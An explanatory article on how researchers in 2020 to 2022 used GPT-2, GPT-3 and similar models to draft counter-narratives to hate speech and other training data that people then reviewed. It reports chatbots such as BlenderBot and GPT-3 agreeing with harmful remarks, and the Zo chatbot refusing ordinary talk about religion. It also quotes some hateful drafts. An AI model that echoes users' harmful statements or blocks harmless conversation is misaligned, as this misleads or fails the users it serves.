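# Safety dialogues drafted by language models and checked by people, 2020 to 2022, and their relation to synthetic alignment data

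## Why safe replies had to be manufactured: chatbots before 2021

Synthetic alignment data is text that a language model writes and developers use to train a model to behave as they intend. Some early examples come from research on safer chatbots between 2020 and 2022, in which a language model (the drafting model) drafted hateful or unethical remarks, and sometimes the replies to them, while people (the reviewers) filtered, rewrote and labelled the drafts.

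Projects divided the writing between models and people in different ways. Some researchers used GPT-2 to draft both hate speech and counter-narratives, which are non-aggressive replies to hate speech that use facts, arguments or other viewpoints. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used the larger model GPT-3 to write the troubled speaker's lines and paid workers to write the guiding replies. Models have since taken over much of the judging and revising as well.

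A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It generates text by repeating this prediction. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually take an existing one and train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few examples in the input and the model continues the pattern, without any further training.

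People contribute mostly as crowdworkers, who are paid per task to complete small jobs that researchers post on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is trained further to produce outputs that the second scores highly. In 2017 researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues wrote in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) that work on learning human preferences was still limited to closed tasks of that sort.

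### The agreeable chatbot

The chatbots of 2020 that could talk about any topic had learned largely from Reddit. Facebook first trained BlenderBot, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on 1.5 billion Reddit examples, then fine-tuned it on far smaller sets of conversations that crowdworkers had written to display personality, empathy and knowledge. Microsoft trained DialoGPT on 147 million Reddit threads.

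These systems were agreeable, which was part of the problem. Kim and colleagues showed that GPT-3, BlenderBot and Meta's language model OPT all condoned the remark "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone". *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) contains similar cases. When a user made fun of old people, BlenderBot's reply began "Old people are gross, I agree" and then moved on to dogs in the park. When another user said they went to the park to take people's things while they weren't looking, BlenderBot replied that this sounded like a lot of fun.

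*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) calls this the yea-sayer effect, and also names it after ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' own phrases back on them. The paper distinguishes it from the instigator effect, in which a system produces the harmful content itself. Its example of an instigator is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users got to post racist abuse within a day of its release in March 2016. Cleaner training data can reduce instigation but does much less about yea-saying, because a reply like "I agree with you!" is harmful only when it follows a harmful remark.

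Chatbots' tendency to agree with offensive comments seems to have come from human conversation. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, took 2,000 Reddit threads, half chosen at random and half because a classifier had flagged the last comment as offensive. They added replies from DialoGPT and GPT-3 and paid five crowdworkers per thread to mark which comments were offensive and which agreed with earlier ones. Of the human replies, 42% of those to offensive comments agreed, compared with 13% of those to safe comments. Baheti and colleagues suspect that most people ignore an offensive comment and that those who answer tend to share its view. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were also almost twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones. The crowdworkers often disagreed about which comments agreed with which, but their pooled labels closely matched a careful annotator's on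 a check of 40 threads.

BlenderBot's polite fine-tuning did not stop it from agreeing with offensive statements. On 250 offensive threads, human judges found it the least offensive of four systems (13.6% of replies, against 26.0% for DialoGPT) but also the most likely to agree (26.0%, against 21.2%). It tended to open with phrases such as "I know right?". The difference in agreement may partly reflect BlenderBot's much larger size, since its replies made sense far more often and a reply that makes no sense cannot agree with anything. But agreement also rose when the model was held fixed. When Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT on inoffensive Reddit replies alone, its offensive output fell from 29.6% to 16.0% while its rate of agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. These rates come from an automatic classifier that was not very good at judging agreement, so the size of the rise is uncertain.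 Still, nothing in these results suggests that a model learns to object by reading polite conversation. As late as 2023, Deng, Lei and colleagues wrote in *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* that most existing systems passively agreed with harmful statements.

### Filters and changes of subject

The crudest remedy was a list of forbidden words. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes a public blacklist for Twitter bots that blocks any message containing a listed string, even inside a longer word. Its creator accepted blocking "homogenous" and "Pakistan" in order to catch slurs.

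A toxicity classifier is a subtler tool, a model that learns from human-labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. Xu, Ju and colleagues used one to check both the user's message and BlenderBot's own reply. If it flagged either, the system sent a canned response. One version gave a noncommittal apology. The other, which evaluators found more engaging, asked "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and proposed a random topic from a list of 1,087. For the user who mocked old people, the topic was Gary Numan. The team also trained the model itself to change the subject, by substituting such a response wherever the training data contained an unsafe exchange. When a user said "Women belong in the home", that version offered to talk about Piccadilly Circus.

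This worked by the team's own measures. The test set held 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot. Judges found 55.0% of plain BlenderBot's replies acceptable. That rose to 87.2% with a standard classifier and 94.4% with a classifier trained on such provocations. In ordinary chats, people liked the filtered bot about as well as the unfiltered one.

Both results make the method look better than it is. A reply that changes the subject will almost always pass a test of safety alone. In the ordinary chats, the best filter changed the subject in just 0.3% of replies, so the comparison measured the filter's drawbacks for people who rarely encountered it.

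A better argument for evasion comes from a study of a chatbot with real users, in which Paranjape and colleagues (2020) found that avoiding the subject reduced repeat abuse more than confronting the users or sympathising with them did. Dinan and colleagues answer that the rate of repeat abuse is the wrong measure, or at least an incomplete one, since a reply can calm a user down and still appear to condone the remark. The disagreement is about whether a reply should end an unpleasant exchange, which a change of subject can do, or respond to what the person said, which it can't. Canned replies stayed in use anyway. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes training them into a later BlenderBot, which could then produce them too often.

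### What the filters blocked

Some developers steered their chatbots away from whole topics. Xu, Ju and colleagues built a second classifier to detect politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. Evaluators preferred to talk to the bot without it, by 63 to 37.

Microsoft had gone further with Zo, Tay's successor. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reported that Zo, at its release, would not discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* described the consequences for ordinary users. Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened, but when the message was "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim," it refused to chat about religion. It brushed off a mention of a bar mitzvah but gave a friendly answer to a mention of church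 on Sunday.

A statistical filter would not necessarily have avoided the problems of Zo's list of trigger words. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied standard techniques for reducing toxic output to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One technique raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger treatment also widened the gap between African-American English and White-aligned English. Perplexity was about three times higher on African-American English in the untreated model, and almost 400 times higher after strong treatment with another technique.

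The cause is the labelled data. Crowdworkers who do not know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and a great deal of real abuse is aimed at minorities, so the name of a group becomes a sign of toxicity in the data, and classifiers learn that association. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 4.1% of the outputs that an automatic toxicity scorer flagged from an ordinary model contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% of those flagged from a model whose training data had been filtered for toxicity. One of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged about a third to be false alarms, though this was a small sample judged by one person. Knowledge of history is also at risk. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the hypothetical case of a model that cannot complete "the Holocaust was" but can complete "the Cultural Revolution was".

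Schlesinger and colleagues had argued that deleting words does not remove racism, and that developers should collect many kinds of conversation about race and train chatbots on them. These would include conversations in which someone rebukes a racist speaker.

### Why nobody had the right conversations

Such conversations are rare. Baheti and colleagues ran their classifiers over 5 million Reddit threads and found only about 10,000 replies that they could confidently label as disagreeing with the previous comment. They left these out of their training data. The true number is certainly higher, since the classifier was weak at spotting disagreement, but the count also includes insults and sarcastic retorts, which no one would want a chatbot to imitate. Kim and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier over the main curated collections of chatbot dialogue and found them overwhelmingly agreeable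 in tone. They knew of no large corpus in which people patiently guide a difficult speaker over several turns.

Kim and colleagues avoided paying people to act out both sides because they thought writing unethical or toxic lines could harm the writers psychologically. The studies they cite concern content moderators, who read abuse for a living. Extending those studies to people who write abuse is a reasonable inference, but researchers had not always made it. Xu, Ju and colleagues had paid crowdworkers to goad chatbots into offensive replies to build their provocation data. About 40% of the 78,874 utterances in the 5,784 conversations are offensive, and the bots produced only a third of those, so people typed roughly 20,000 offensive lines. These were most often hate speech against groups, personal attacks and other abuse without swear words. The team later rewrote the instructions to suggest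 open questions on sensitive topics instead of profanity, after which the workers' lines became less offensive and the bots' replies became more offensive.

A drafting model can take over the writing, but whoever answers a cruel remark from GPT-3 must still read it. Kim and colleagues concede that reading such remarks can upset people. They admitted only adults, warned them about the content, let them return any item, referred them to a crisis line and paid about 15 dollars an hour. The argument from harm therefore supports using drafting models to reduce crowdworkers' exposure, but not to eliminate it.

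### Rules of thumb and the three seed corpora

A drafting model starts from a seed, an existing human-written text. A person who writes a guiding reply needs a reason to offer the speaker, and that reason can come from a rule of thumb, a one-sentence social norm that joins a judgment to an action. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 rules of thumb, and its stock example is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

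Social Chemistry 101 began with 104,000 one-sentence situations: titles from two Reddit forums, r/confessions (32,000) and r/amitheasshole (30,000), sentences from a corpus of short stories (30,000), and headings from the Dear Abby advice column (12,000). Crowdworkers read a situation and wrote one to five rules, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of how to behave. Each rule had to make sense on its own and apply to other situations. "It is rude to be selfish" was about right, but a rule about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother was too narrow.

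The rules for one situation can conflict. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the collection includes rules that injuring people is unacceptable, that people should not steal, that betraying a friend is bad, and that it is OK to want revenge. Forbes and colleagues meant the rules to describe what English-speaking people in North America tend to think, not to settle who is right. A chatbot that quotes such a rule to a user turns the description into advice, which the corpus does not justify.

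ETHICS, a dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, contains more than 130,000 examples and tests whether a model can predict common moral judgments. Its commonsense part combines longer Reddit posts with short scenarios by crowdworkers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. The crowdworkers had to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the team removed those that workers disagreed on. A typical example of wrongdoing is "I shoved the kids into the street during traffic." Crowdworkers did write wrongdoing on request for ETHICS, but only in a sentence or two that wasn't addressed to a victim.

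Models of 2020 did poorly on ETHICS. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) found that GPT-4 did much better and concluded that common human values are not the hard problem. That may be right, but ETHICS tests only whether a model recognises that an act is wrong, which is a different skill from answering the person who did it. ETHICS is still used as a test, for instance in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

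The Social Bias Inference Corpus, which Sap and colleagues published in 2020, covers prejudice. It contains toxic and stereotyping posts, with labels for toxicity and a plain statement of what each post implies. For example, the post "Do you expect a man to do cooking cleaning and washing?" is labeled with the implication "Women should do the house chores." These statements help because a reply can dispute a stated claim much more easily than a sneer. Since the posts already existed, researchers did not have to pay anyone to invent them.

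## 2020 to 2022: GPT-2 drafts hate speech and replies, trained reviewers correct them

By 2020, researchers could easily collect hate speech, but good replies to it were scarce. The people most practised at writing them are operators, the staff and volunteers whom non-governmental organisations (NGOs) train to answer hateful posts on social media. For *CONAN*, Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues (2019) asked more than 100 operators from three NGOs in Britain, France and Italy to answer typical anti-Muslim statements. The operators spent more than 500 person-hours producing 4,078 pairs, each a hateful statement with a counter-narrative, or about eight minutes per counter-narrative. Sessions lasted only three hours because a pilot had shown that operators were too tired to be effective after that.

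Replies to hate speech from social media and crowdworkers were cheaper to collect than replies from NGO operators, but they were worse. For *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) sampled 100 pairs of hate speech and reply from each source and sorted the replies by type. Half of the sampled social media replies were hostile. The crowdworkers had written about 41,000 replies after brief instructions, and none of the 100 sampled were hostile, but 76 only denounced the language of the post. Of the 100 sampled replies from NGO operators, 81 used other arguments, such as facts. The team wanted the operators' quality in close to the crowdworkers' quantity, so they had a language model imitate the operators and had people check its drafts.

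### How the pipeline worked

Tekiroğlu and colleagues used the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as their drafting model. They fine-tuned it on 5,366 English pairs of hateful statements and counter-narratives from CONAN, including paraphrases and translations, with markers showing where each statement and counter-narrative began and ended. They then gave the model a hateful statement to continue. It chose each next word at random from the most likely candidates, which together held 90% of the probability. This method, called nucleus sampling, excludes the improbable words that lead to most nonsense.

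After replying to the original statement, GPT-2 went on to write more hateful statements and replies, all with the markers in the right places. The team discarded the reply to the original statement and kept the roughly 2,700 extra pairs, so GPT-2 drafted both the hateful statement and the reply in every pair from this experiment.

Many of the drafts were bad. One reply to the claim that Muslims do not belong in civilised Europe supported it: "Muslims cannot excel at anything". Another attributed a right to "book his escape from cruelty and oppression" to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

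Three reviewers without NGO training scored the drafts, with two of them scoring each pair. The scale ran from 0 (unsuitable) through 1 (suitable after small changes) and 2 (suitable) to 3 (extremely good). A strict filter kept the 276 pairs (10.0%) that both reviewers scored 2 or higher, and a loose filter kept the 902 pairs (32.6%) that both scored 1 or higher. Most of the remaining pairs had at least one 0, and in 5.2% of pairs the hateful statement itself was malformed.

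The team also trained a classifier on these scores and on CONAN pairs to see whether a program could do the filtering. The classifier accepted 40.2% of drafts. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad pairs, about three quarters of the pairs it accepted were good.

In the last step, five operators from a British NGO each judged 80 pairs. These included unfiltered drafts and drafts that had passed through the loose filter, the strict filter or the classifier. For each pair, the operators could accept, edit or discard the counter-narrative.

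### Repetition rate, novelty and HTER

The counter-narrative studies share three measures. One of them, the repetition rate, comes from machine translation. Cettolo, Bertoldi and Federico (2014), in *The Repetition Rate of Text as a Predictor of the Effectiveness*, used it to predict how much a translation system would gain by learning from a translator's corrections during the work. Repetition was useful there because a correction helps only if the same phrase comes up again.

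To compute the rate, one slides a window of 1,000 words through the text and finds what share of the different words inside it occur more than once. One does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares:

RR = (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄)^(1/4)

Here sₙ is the share of distinct n-word sequences that recur within a window. The result is 0 if no sequences recur and 1 if all do, and the counter-narrative studies report it as a percentage. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so the fixed window makes collections of different sizes comparable.

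Novelty measures how far new text departs from the training data. It builds on Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. Text that copies the training data has a novelty near 0. GPT-2 fine-tuned on CONAN reached 0.70, while a smaller model trained from scratch on the same pairs reached only 0.10, so it was mostly copying them. Gibberish would score well on both novelty and repetition rate because neither measures whether text makes sense.

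HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate, measures editing effort. It is the smallest number of words that someone must insert, delete, replace or move to turn a draft into its corrected version, divided by the length of the corrected version. The usual ceiling is 0.4, above which a person might as well write the text from scratch. The counter-narrative researchers take this figure from a machine translation study, *Coping with the Subjectivity of Human Judgements in MT Quality Estimation* (Turchi, Negri and Federico, 2013). Turchi and colleagues distrust simple cut-offs, because a draft whose first 30% is right may take less work to correct than one with half its words right but scattered.

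HTER also doesn't measure how much an edit matters. *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* (Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues, 2021) includes a pair in which GPT-2 answered the claim that Jews were responsible for the 9/11 attacks by saying that the attacks "were committed by Muslims". The reviewer changed "Muslims" to "al Qaeda extremists". Those three edits in a 24-word reply give an HTER of about 0.13, but without them the reply would have defended one group by blaming another.

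### Whose time the drafts saved

The table gives the average seconds per pair for each route in the 2020 experiment. The column of sums is not in the published figures.

| Route | Experts' time | Non-experts' time | Sum | Drafts that experts accepted or edited | Repetition rate | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing without drafts | 480 | 0 | 480 | – | 2.72 | – |
| Unfiltered drafts | 76 | 0 | 76 | 45% | 3.56 | 0.73 |
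| Loose filter | 72 | 215 | 287 | 54% | 4.31 | 0.70 |
| Classifier | 68 | 0 | 68 | 63% | 4.48 | 0.68 |
| Strict filter | 49 | 703 | 752 | 72% | 5.70 | 0.65 |

Experts spent the least time under the strict filter, but the total time was higher than for writing without drafts. A reviewer needed about 35 seconds per score, so the two scores for each draft took 70 seconds. Only one draft in ten passed, so the non-experts spent about 700 seconds for each pair that did. Experts then discarded 28% of the pairs they received, which raised the non-experts' time to about 976 seconds per pair kept in the data.

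Experts saved nearly all of their time simply by having a draft to work from. Unfiltered drafts cut their time by 404 seconds, and the strict filter cut it by another 27. To justify the strict filter on time alone, an expert's second would have to be worth about 26 of a non-expert's. That may be reasonable, since NGO operators are few and hard to recruit. But filtering with the classifier achieved most of the total saving, bringing the experts' time to 68 seconds, and nobody had to read the drafts before they did. The classifier needed the non-experts' scores as training data, which took them about 54 hours at 70 seconds a pair, but this scoring only has to be done once.

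The 480-second figure comes from the CONAN sessions, where other operators worked in three languages, and not from the five people who edited the drafts. A later field test suggests that the comparison overstates how much time the drafts saved. In *Empowering NGOs in countering online hate messages*, Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2021) gave operators a tool that suggested four existing replies from CONAN and generated no new ones. Operators who edited a suggestion took between 2.1 and 5.0 minutes on average, depending on the country. Those who saw the suggestions but wrote their own reply took between 3.6 and 5.0 minutes, also well below the eight minutes in the CONAN sessions. The British group, which had the most training, was slightly faster writing its own replies than editing.

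So either eight minutes is too high a baseline, or much of the help comes from seeing some ideas before starting. Chung and colleagues suspect that the suggestions steer what operators write. GPT-2's drafts probably saved the experts a lot of time, but the sixfold saving in the table is hard to trust.

The experts were fast partly because they were selective. HTER was between 0.1 and 0.2 on every route, far below the ceiling, which means they edited only the drafts that needed little work and discarded the rest. On the unfiltered route, they discarded more than half.

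### Why strict filtering made the replies duller

As the filter became stricter, the replies became more alike. The repetition rate rose from 3.56 for unfiltered drafts to 5.70 after the strict filter, and novelty fell from 0.73 to 0.65. When Tekiroğlu and colleagues read the remaining pairs, they found many more generic replies. Some denied the hateful statement without giving a reason, and others asked "How can you say this about an entire faith?"

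Generic replies survive review because they contain little to object to. "How can you say this about an entire faith?" answers almost any attack on a religion and contains no facts that could be wrong. A specific reply makes a claim that may be false, off the point or oddly put, and one doubtful reviewer is enough to reject it. If each reviewer independently approves 90% of generic replies but only 50% of specific ones, a generic reply is 1.8 times as likely as a specific one to pass a single reviewer, and 3.2 times as likely to pass two who must agree (81% against 25%). These approval rates are invented, but any rule that requires agreement will increase the advantage of generic replies. The team's instructions to score by intuition and not overthink probably added to the effect.

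The loss is visible in the published samples. One reply that passed the strict filter answers the statement that Muslims should not stay in Europe with "How can you say that about an entire faith of 1.6 billion people?" A reply that the classifier passed argues that Muslims have belonged to European society for centuries and took part in its politics in the 19th century. That is a much better counter-narrative if it is accurate, but a reviewer has to know some history to approve it.

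The classifier had a milder form of the same weakness. Versions that rarely passed bad pairs tended to do so by favouring stock replies like "Evidence please?", so the team chose a version that balanced the number of bad pairs it passed against the number of good pairs it missed.

### Retraining on corrected drafts

Fanton and colleagues trained the model on the reviewers' corrected pairs, which the 2020 pipeline had not done. Twenty experts from two NGOs first wrote 880 seed pairs about nine targets of hate, including Jews, migrants, women and disabled people. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on these pairs and had it draft new ones, which reviewers worked through until they had accepted 620. The team then started again from the original GPT-2, fine-tuned it on the seeds plus the accepted pairs, and collected 500 more. Two further rounds brought the total to 3,000. The seeds are version 1 of the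 dataset, and the four batches of reviewed drafts are versions 2 to 5.

The reviewers were three interns who trained for two weeks. They read NGO guidelines, all 880 seed pairs and 100 pairs that an expert had corrected, and practised on drafts of their own. They could accept, edit or discard a pair, and had to check any fact or statistic. For example, one draft had hate crimes "down to 28 percent, since 2014", and the reviewer changed this to say that they had almost doubled. The team limited the interns to two or three hours of this material a day and met them weekly to ask about distress.

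The percentages in the next table are shares of the drafts that reviewers examined. The imbalance score is 0 when the pairs are spread evenly over the seven main targets of hate, and it was 2.2 for the expert seeds. The last four rows come from a second set of experiments, which started from the fifth version.

| Batch | Accepted untouched | Accepted after editing | Discarded | HTER | Novelty | Repetition rate | Imbalance |
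|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second version | 1.5% | 35.8% | 62.7% | 0.44 | 0.818 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Third version | 1.9% | 34.0% | 64.1% | 0.41 | 0.792 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Fourth version | 5.7% | 47.1% | 47.3% | 0.35 | 0.766 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Fifth version | 10.9% | 50.1% | 39.0% | 0.27 | 0.738 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Repair: outside prompts | 5.1% | 53.1% | 41.8% | 0.33 | 0.755 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Repair: argument training | 6.4% | 56.1% | 37.6% | 0.31 | 0.728 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
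| Repair: target labels | 3.3% | 60.3% | 36.4% | 0.37 | 0.752 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Repair: all three | 4.2% | 66.2% | 29.6% | 0.35 | 0.760 | 5.6 | 2.1 |

Retraining reduced the reviewers' effort. In the second version they accepted just over a third of the drafts, and those needed so much editing that writing from scratch might have been as quick. By the fifth version they accepted 61%, and the editing rate (HTER) had fallen well below 0.4.

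But the pairs were also becoming more alike. The interns reported that the pairs they accepted without edits were short and stereotyped, typically some variant of "It's unfair to say this about an entire religion", so the rise in unedited acceptances from 1.5% to 10.9% was partly due to more stock replies.

In the fifth version, the hateful statements were more repetitive than the counter-narratives, with a repetition rate of 15.6 against 5.7. They also needed less editing, with an HTER of 0.19 against 0.31. GPT-2 had learned to reproduce the sort of hateful sentence that reviewers had already approved, and such sentences need no correction. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore came from this loss of variety.

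Practice may also explain some of it. The same three interns reviewed every batch, and Fanton and colleagues had no comparison in which the interns kept editing drafts from a model that was not retrained. They treat the second version as that comparison, but the interns had the least experience then.

The range of targets narrowed as well. The team started each run by giving GPT-2 only the marker that opens a hateful statement, so the model generated the target itself. A group that is common in the training data will then be common in the drafts, the accepted pairs and the next round of training data. Nucleus sampling may have sped this up, since it discards improbable continuations, including rare targets. By the fifth version, more than half of the pairs were about Muslims, while the shares about Jews, migrants and disabled people had been falling from batch to batch. The imbalance among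 targets had already risen from 2.2 in the seeds to 3.2 in the first batch of drafts, before any retraining on the model's own output. Retraining then made it worse, mostly in the last round.

GPT-2 contributed some new material. In every batch it introduced more new words than the reviewers did (5.3% against 3.3% in the fifth version), though the reviewers were told to edit as little as possible. Fanton and colleagues also found arguments in its drafts that appeared in none of the training pairs. In one draft, GPT-2 answered the complaint that gay people impose their preferences on others by citing figures on suicide attempts among young gay people and asking who was imposing on whom.

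### Four repairs

Fanton and colleagues then tried four ways of restoring variety. All four started from the fifth version, and each produced 500 pairs.

The outside prompts were plain statements of prejudice from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The team took the same number of statements for each target and had GPT-2 continue from them, so people had in effect written the hate speech and the model mainly supplied the reply. For the argument training, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 first on 128,178 pairs of opposing claims from Kialo, an online debating site, and then on the hate speech pairs. They prompted this version with hateful statements already in the dataset. The simplest repair was to add target labels to the opening marker, so the team could request a pair about a particular group, such as migrants. The fourth repair combined the other three. In every case, reviewers saw only the first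 five pairs from each run, so that no single theme would dominate.

All four reduced imbalance and repetition. The three that used outside text reduced both more than the labels alone, which left imbalance at 3.1 and the repetition rate at 6.0. The combination gave the highest novelty and acceptance rate, with 70% of drafts accepted or edited. But far fewer drafts were good enough to accept without edits, and HTER rose again to between 0.31 and 0.37, still under the ceiling.

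Most of the improvement was in the hate speech. The novelty of the counter-narratives barely changed, from 0.737 before the repairs to between 0.741 and 0.745 after, though their repetition rate fell from 5.7 to between 4.1 and 4.5. It's hard to say how much each repair achieved, because all four steered the model towards particular targets and limited reviewers to five pairs per run. Those two steps alone might explain much of the better balance.

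When the team fine-tuned GPT-2 only on data from the debating site Kialo, the model answered a call to kill all Jews by proposing alternatives, "such as converting them to another religion". This reply argues against the killing, but a counter-narrative must also reject the aim behind it.

The finished dataset has 5,003 pairs. Muslims are still the largest target group, at 27% of the pairs, while disabled people are the target in 4%. Researchers have continued to use the dataset. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, a 2026 survey, lists it alongside CONAN and notes that its counter-narratives are not labeled by strategy.

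### Whole dialogues

A pair ends after one reply, but people who post hateful remarks usually answer back. To collect longer exchanges, Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022) built a dataset called DIALOCONAN, described in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*. Two NGO operators, each with more than ten years' experience, wrote 222 fictitious dialogues of four, six or eight turns between a hater and an operator. The operators told the team that repeating the same hateful content was frustrating.

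The team then tested 19 drafting strategies in three sessions, with three trained interns again reviewing the drafts. In the first session, seven strategies joined existing pairs from the 2021 dataset into longer conversations. These conversations needed little editing (an average HTER of 0.18), but reviewers had to move 18% of the turns to make them flow. In the second session, six strategies used paraphrasing models to reword the counter-narratives in existing dialogues, and the HTER was 0.36.

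In the third session, models wrote whole dialogues from an opening hateful remark supplied by the researchers, adding one turn at a time until there were eight. The researchers tried Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT and Google's general-purpose language model T5. One T5 setup used a single model for both speakers. The other alternated between two models, one fine-tuned to write only hate speech and the other only counter-narratives.

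Each arrangement came in two versions, making six strategies. One version learned only from the experts' dialogues, and reviewers deleted 50% of the turns from DialoGPT, 77% from the single T5 and 85% from the pair of T5 models. The other version also learned from the corrected dialogues of the first session, and deletions fell to 17%, 34% and 39%. HTER fell from 0.60–0.68 to 0.36–0.41. The most likely explanation is the amount of data, since the first version had fewer than 180 dialogues to learn from after the team set aside a fifth for development and testing.

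DialoGPT's turns were more varied than T5's and reviewers could save more of them, but it sometimes mixed up the speakers and put hateful text where the counter-narrative belonged. Reviewers moved 8% to 11% of DialoGPT's turns and none of T5's. T5's dialogues had a better structure but were vague and stereotyped. Before editing, T5's repetition rate was between 10.6 and 20.7, compared with about 8 for DialoGPT.

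Averaged over all six strategies, reviewers deleted 41% of the turns in the third session, and HTER was 0.45, above the usual limit. Bonaldi and colleagues conclude that joining existing pairs is the cautious choice, and that generating whole dialogues suits a more creative collection but requires more corrections. Although someone has to write the pairs first, the joined pairs made the third session workable.

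DIALOCONAN contains 3,059 dialogues with 16,625 turns. A senior NGO expert read a random sample from each session and approved every dialogue in it. To limit misuse, the team ended every dialogue with a counter-narrative and kept the hateful lines as simple and stereotyped as they could, so some of the sameness in those lines was deliberate.

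## Late 2021 to early 2022: the case for people as editors and judges of GPT-3

GPT-2 could draft counter-narratives only after researchers had fine-tuned it on hundreds or thousands of expert pairs. With GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, few-shot prompting was often enough, so teams could have a model draft a kind of text without first collecting many examples of it. Between late 2021 and March 2022, three teams used models of this size to build datasets unrelated to dialogue. Each team had a model write the first version and people check it, but the amount of checking differed greatly.

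### Biographies of invented people

To build a better test of whether a program can turn a list of facts into prose, a team at Google invented 2,249 people for *SynthBio* (Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2021). The existing test, WikiBio, pairs the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages with the opening paragraphs of the same pages, but the two often don't match. A large model may also have learned about famous people in training.

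A template set each person's gender, nationality, birth date and occupation. A Google model with 137 billion parameters, similar in size to GPT-3, filled in the other details, such as schools, awards and cause of death. Paid raters in Hyderabad, India, corrected the resulting list of details. The model then wrote three biographies from each list, and raters corrected those too. They threw out 43% of the 8,304 drafts and edited 97% of the ones they kept.

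The corrected biographies mention 86% of the listed facts, compared with 44% in WikiBio, and evaluators found them just as fluent. Raters spent about four minutes on each biography, but it is unclear whether the method saved any time because the team didn't time anyone writing one from scratch.

The corrected biographies are also biased towards the West. The template drew nationalities from a wide range of countries, but the model supplied too many Western institutions and awards. In one biography, a Korean man serves in the US military, and in another, a Georgian athlete competes for the United States at the Olympics. About 5% of the invented people have a PhD, compared with 2% of Americans. A rater who sees one biography at a time has little reason to object, since some Koreans do serve in the US military, so the bias shows up only when someone counts across the whole collection.

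Raters could see pronoun errors in a single biography, and their instructions told them to fix these errors, but some remained, especially in biographies of non-binary people. Yuan and colleagues argued strongly against building datasets without human involvement, but they thought human revision was unlikely to remove the subtler biases.

### How WANLI worked

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) made the fullest case for this division of labour in *WANLI*. Their dataset is for natural language inference, the task of deciding how a first sentence (the premise) relates to a second (the hypothesis). If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true in an entailment, must be false in a contradiction, and could be either in a neutral pair. For example, "1 percent of the seats were vacant" entails "99 percent of the seats were occupied."

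Researchers had usually built such data by giving crowdworkers a premise and asking them to write a hypothesis of each kind. A fairly small number of workers write a huge number of sentences this way, and they repeat habits, such as putting "no" or "not" in the contradictions. A model can learn these habits and guess the label without comparing the two sentences.

Liu and colleagues first found the hard examples in MultiNLI, a crowdsourced collection of 393,000 pairs. They trained a classifier on it and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They counted a pair as ambiguous when the classifier's confidence in the correct label varied widely between passes. The most ambiguous quarter, 98,176 pairs, became the seeds. For each seed, they found four more pairs with the same label that the classifier represented internally in a similar way. These groups tend to share a type of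 reasoning rather than a topic. In one group, every pair requires working out what remains of a whole, as with the 1% and 99% of seats.

Next, the team showed the second-largest version of GPT-3 each group of five pairs and asked it, five times per seed, for another pair with the same relationship. The run took three days in November 2021, cost $678 and produced 372,404 usable pairs.

An automatic filter then removed obvious failures, mostly pairs in which the premise and the hypothesis were identical. It ranked the rest by an estimate of ambiguity. The classifier had not trained on these new pairs, so the team ran each one through the five saved copies and measured how much their predictions varied:

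σ(x) = max over y of SD over e of pₑ(y | x)

Here pₑ(y | x) is the probability that copy e assigns to label y for the pair x, and SD is the standard deviation across the five copies. The score is near 0 if the copies all agree and rises if they disagree about any label. It is a rough estimate of ambiguity. On 3,928 pairs held out of training as a check, it correlated at 0.53 with the ambiguity the team measured during training. The filter kept the higher-scoring half, with equal numbers for each intended label.

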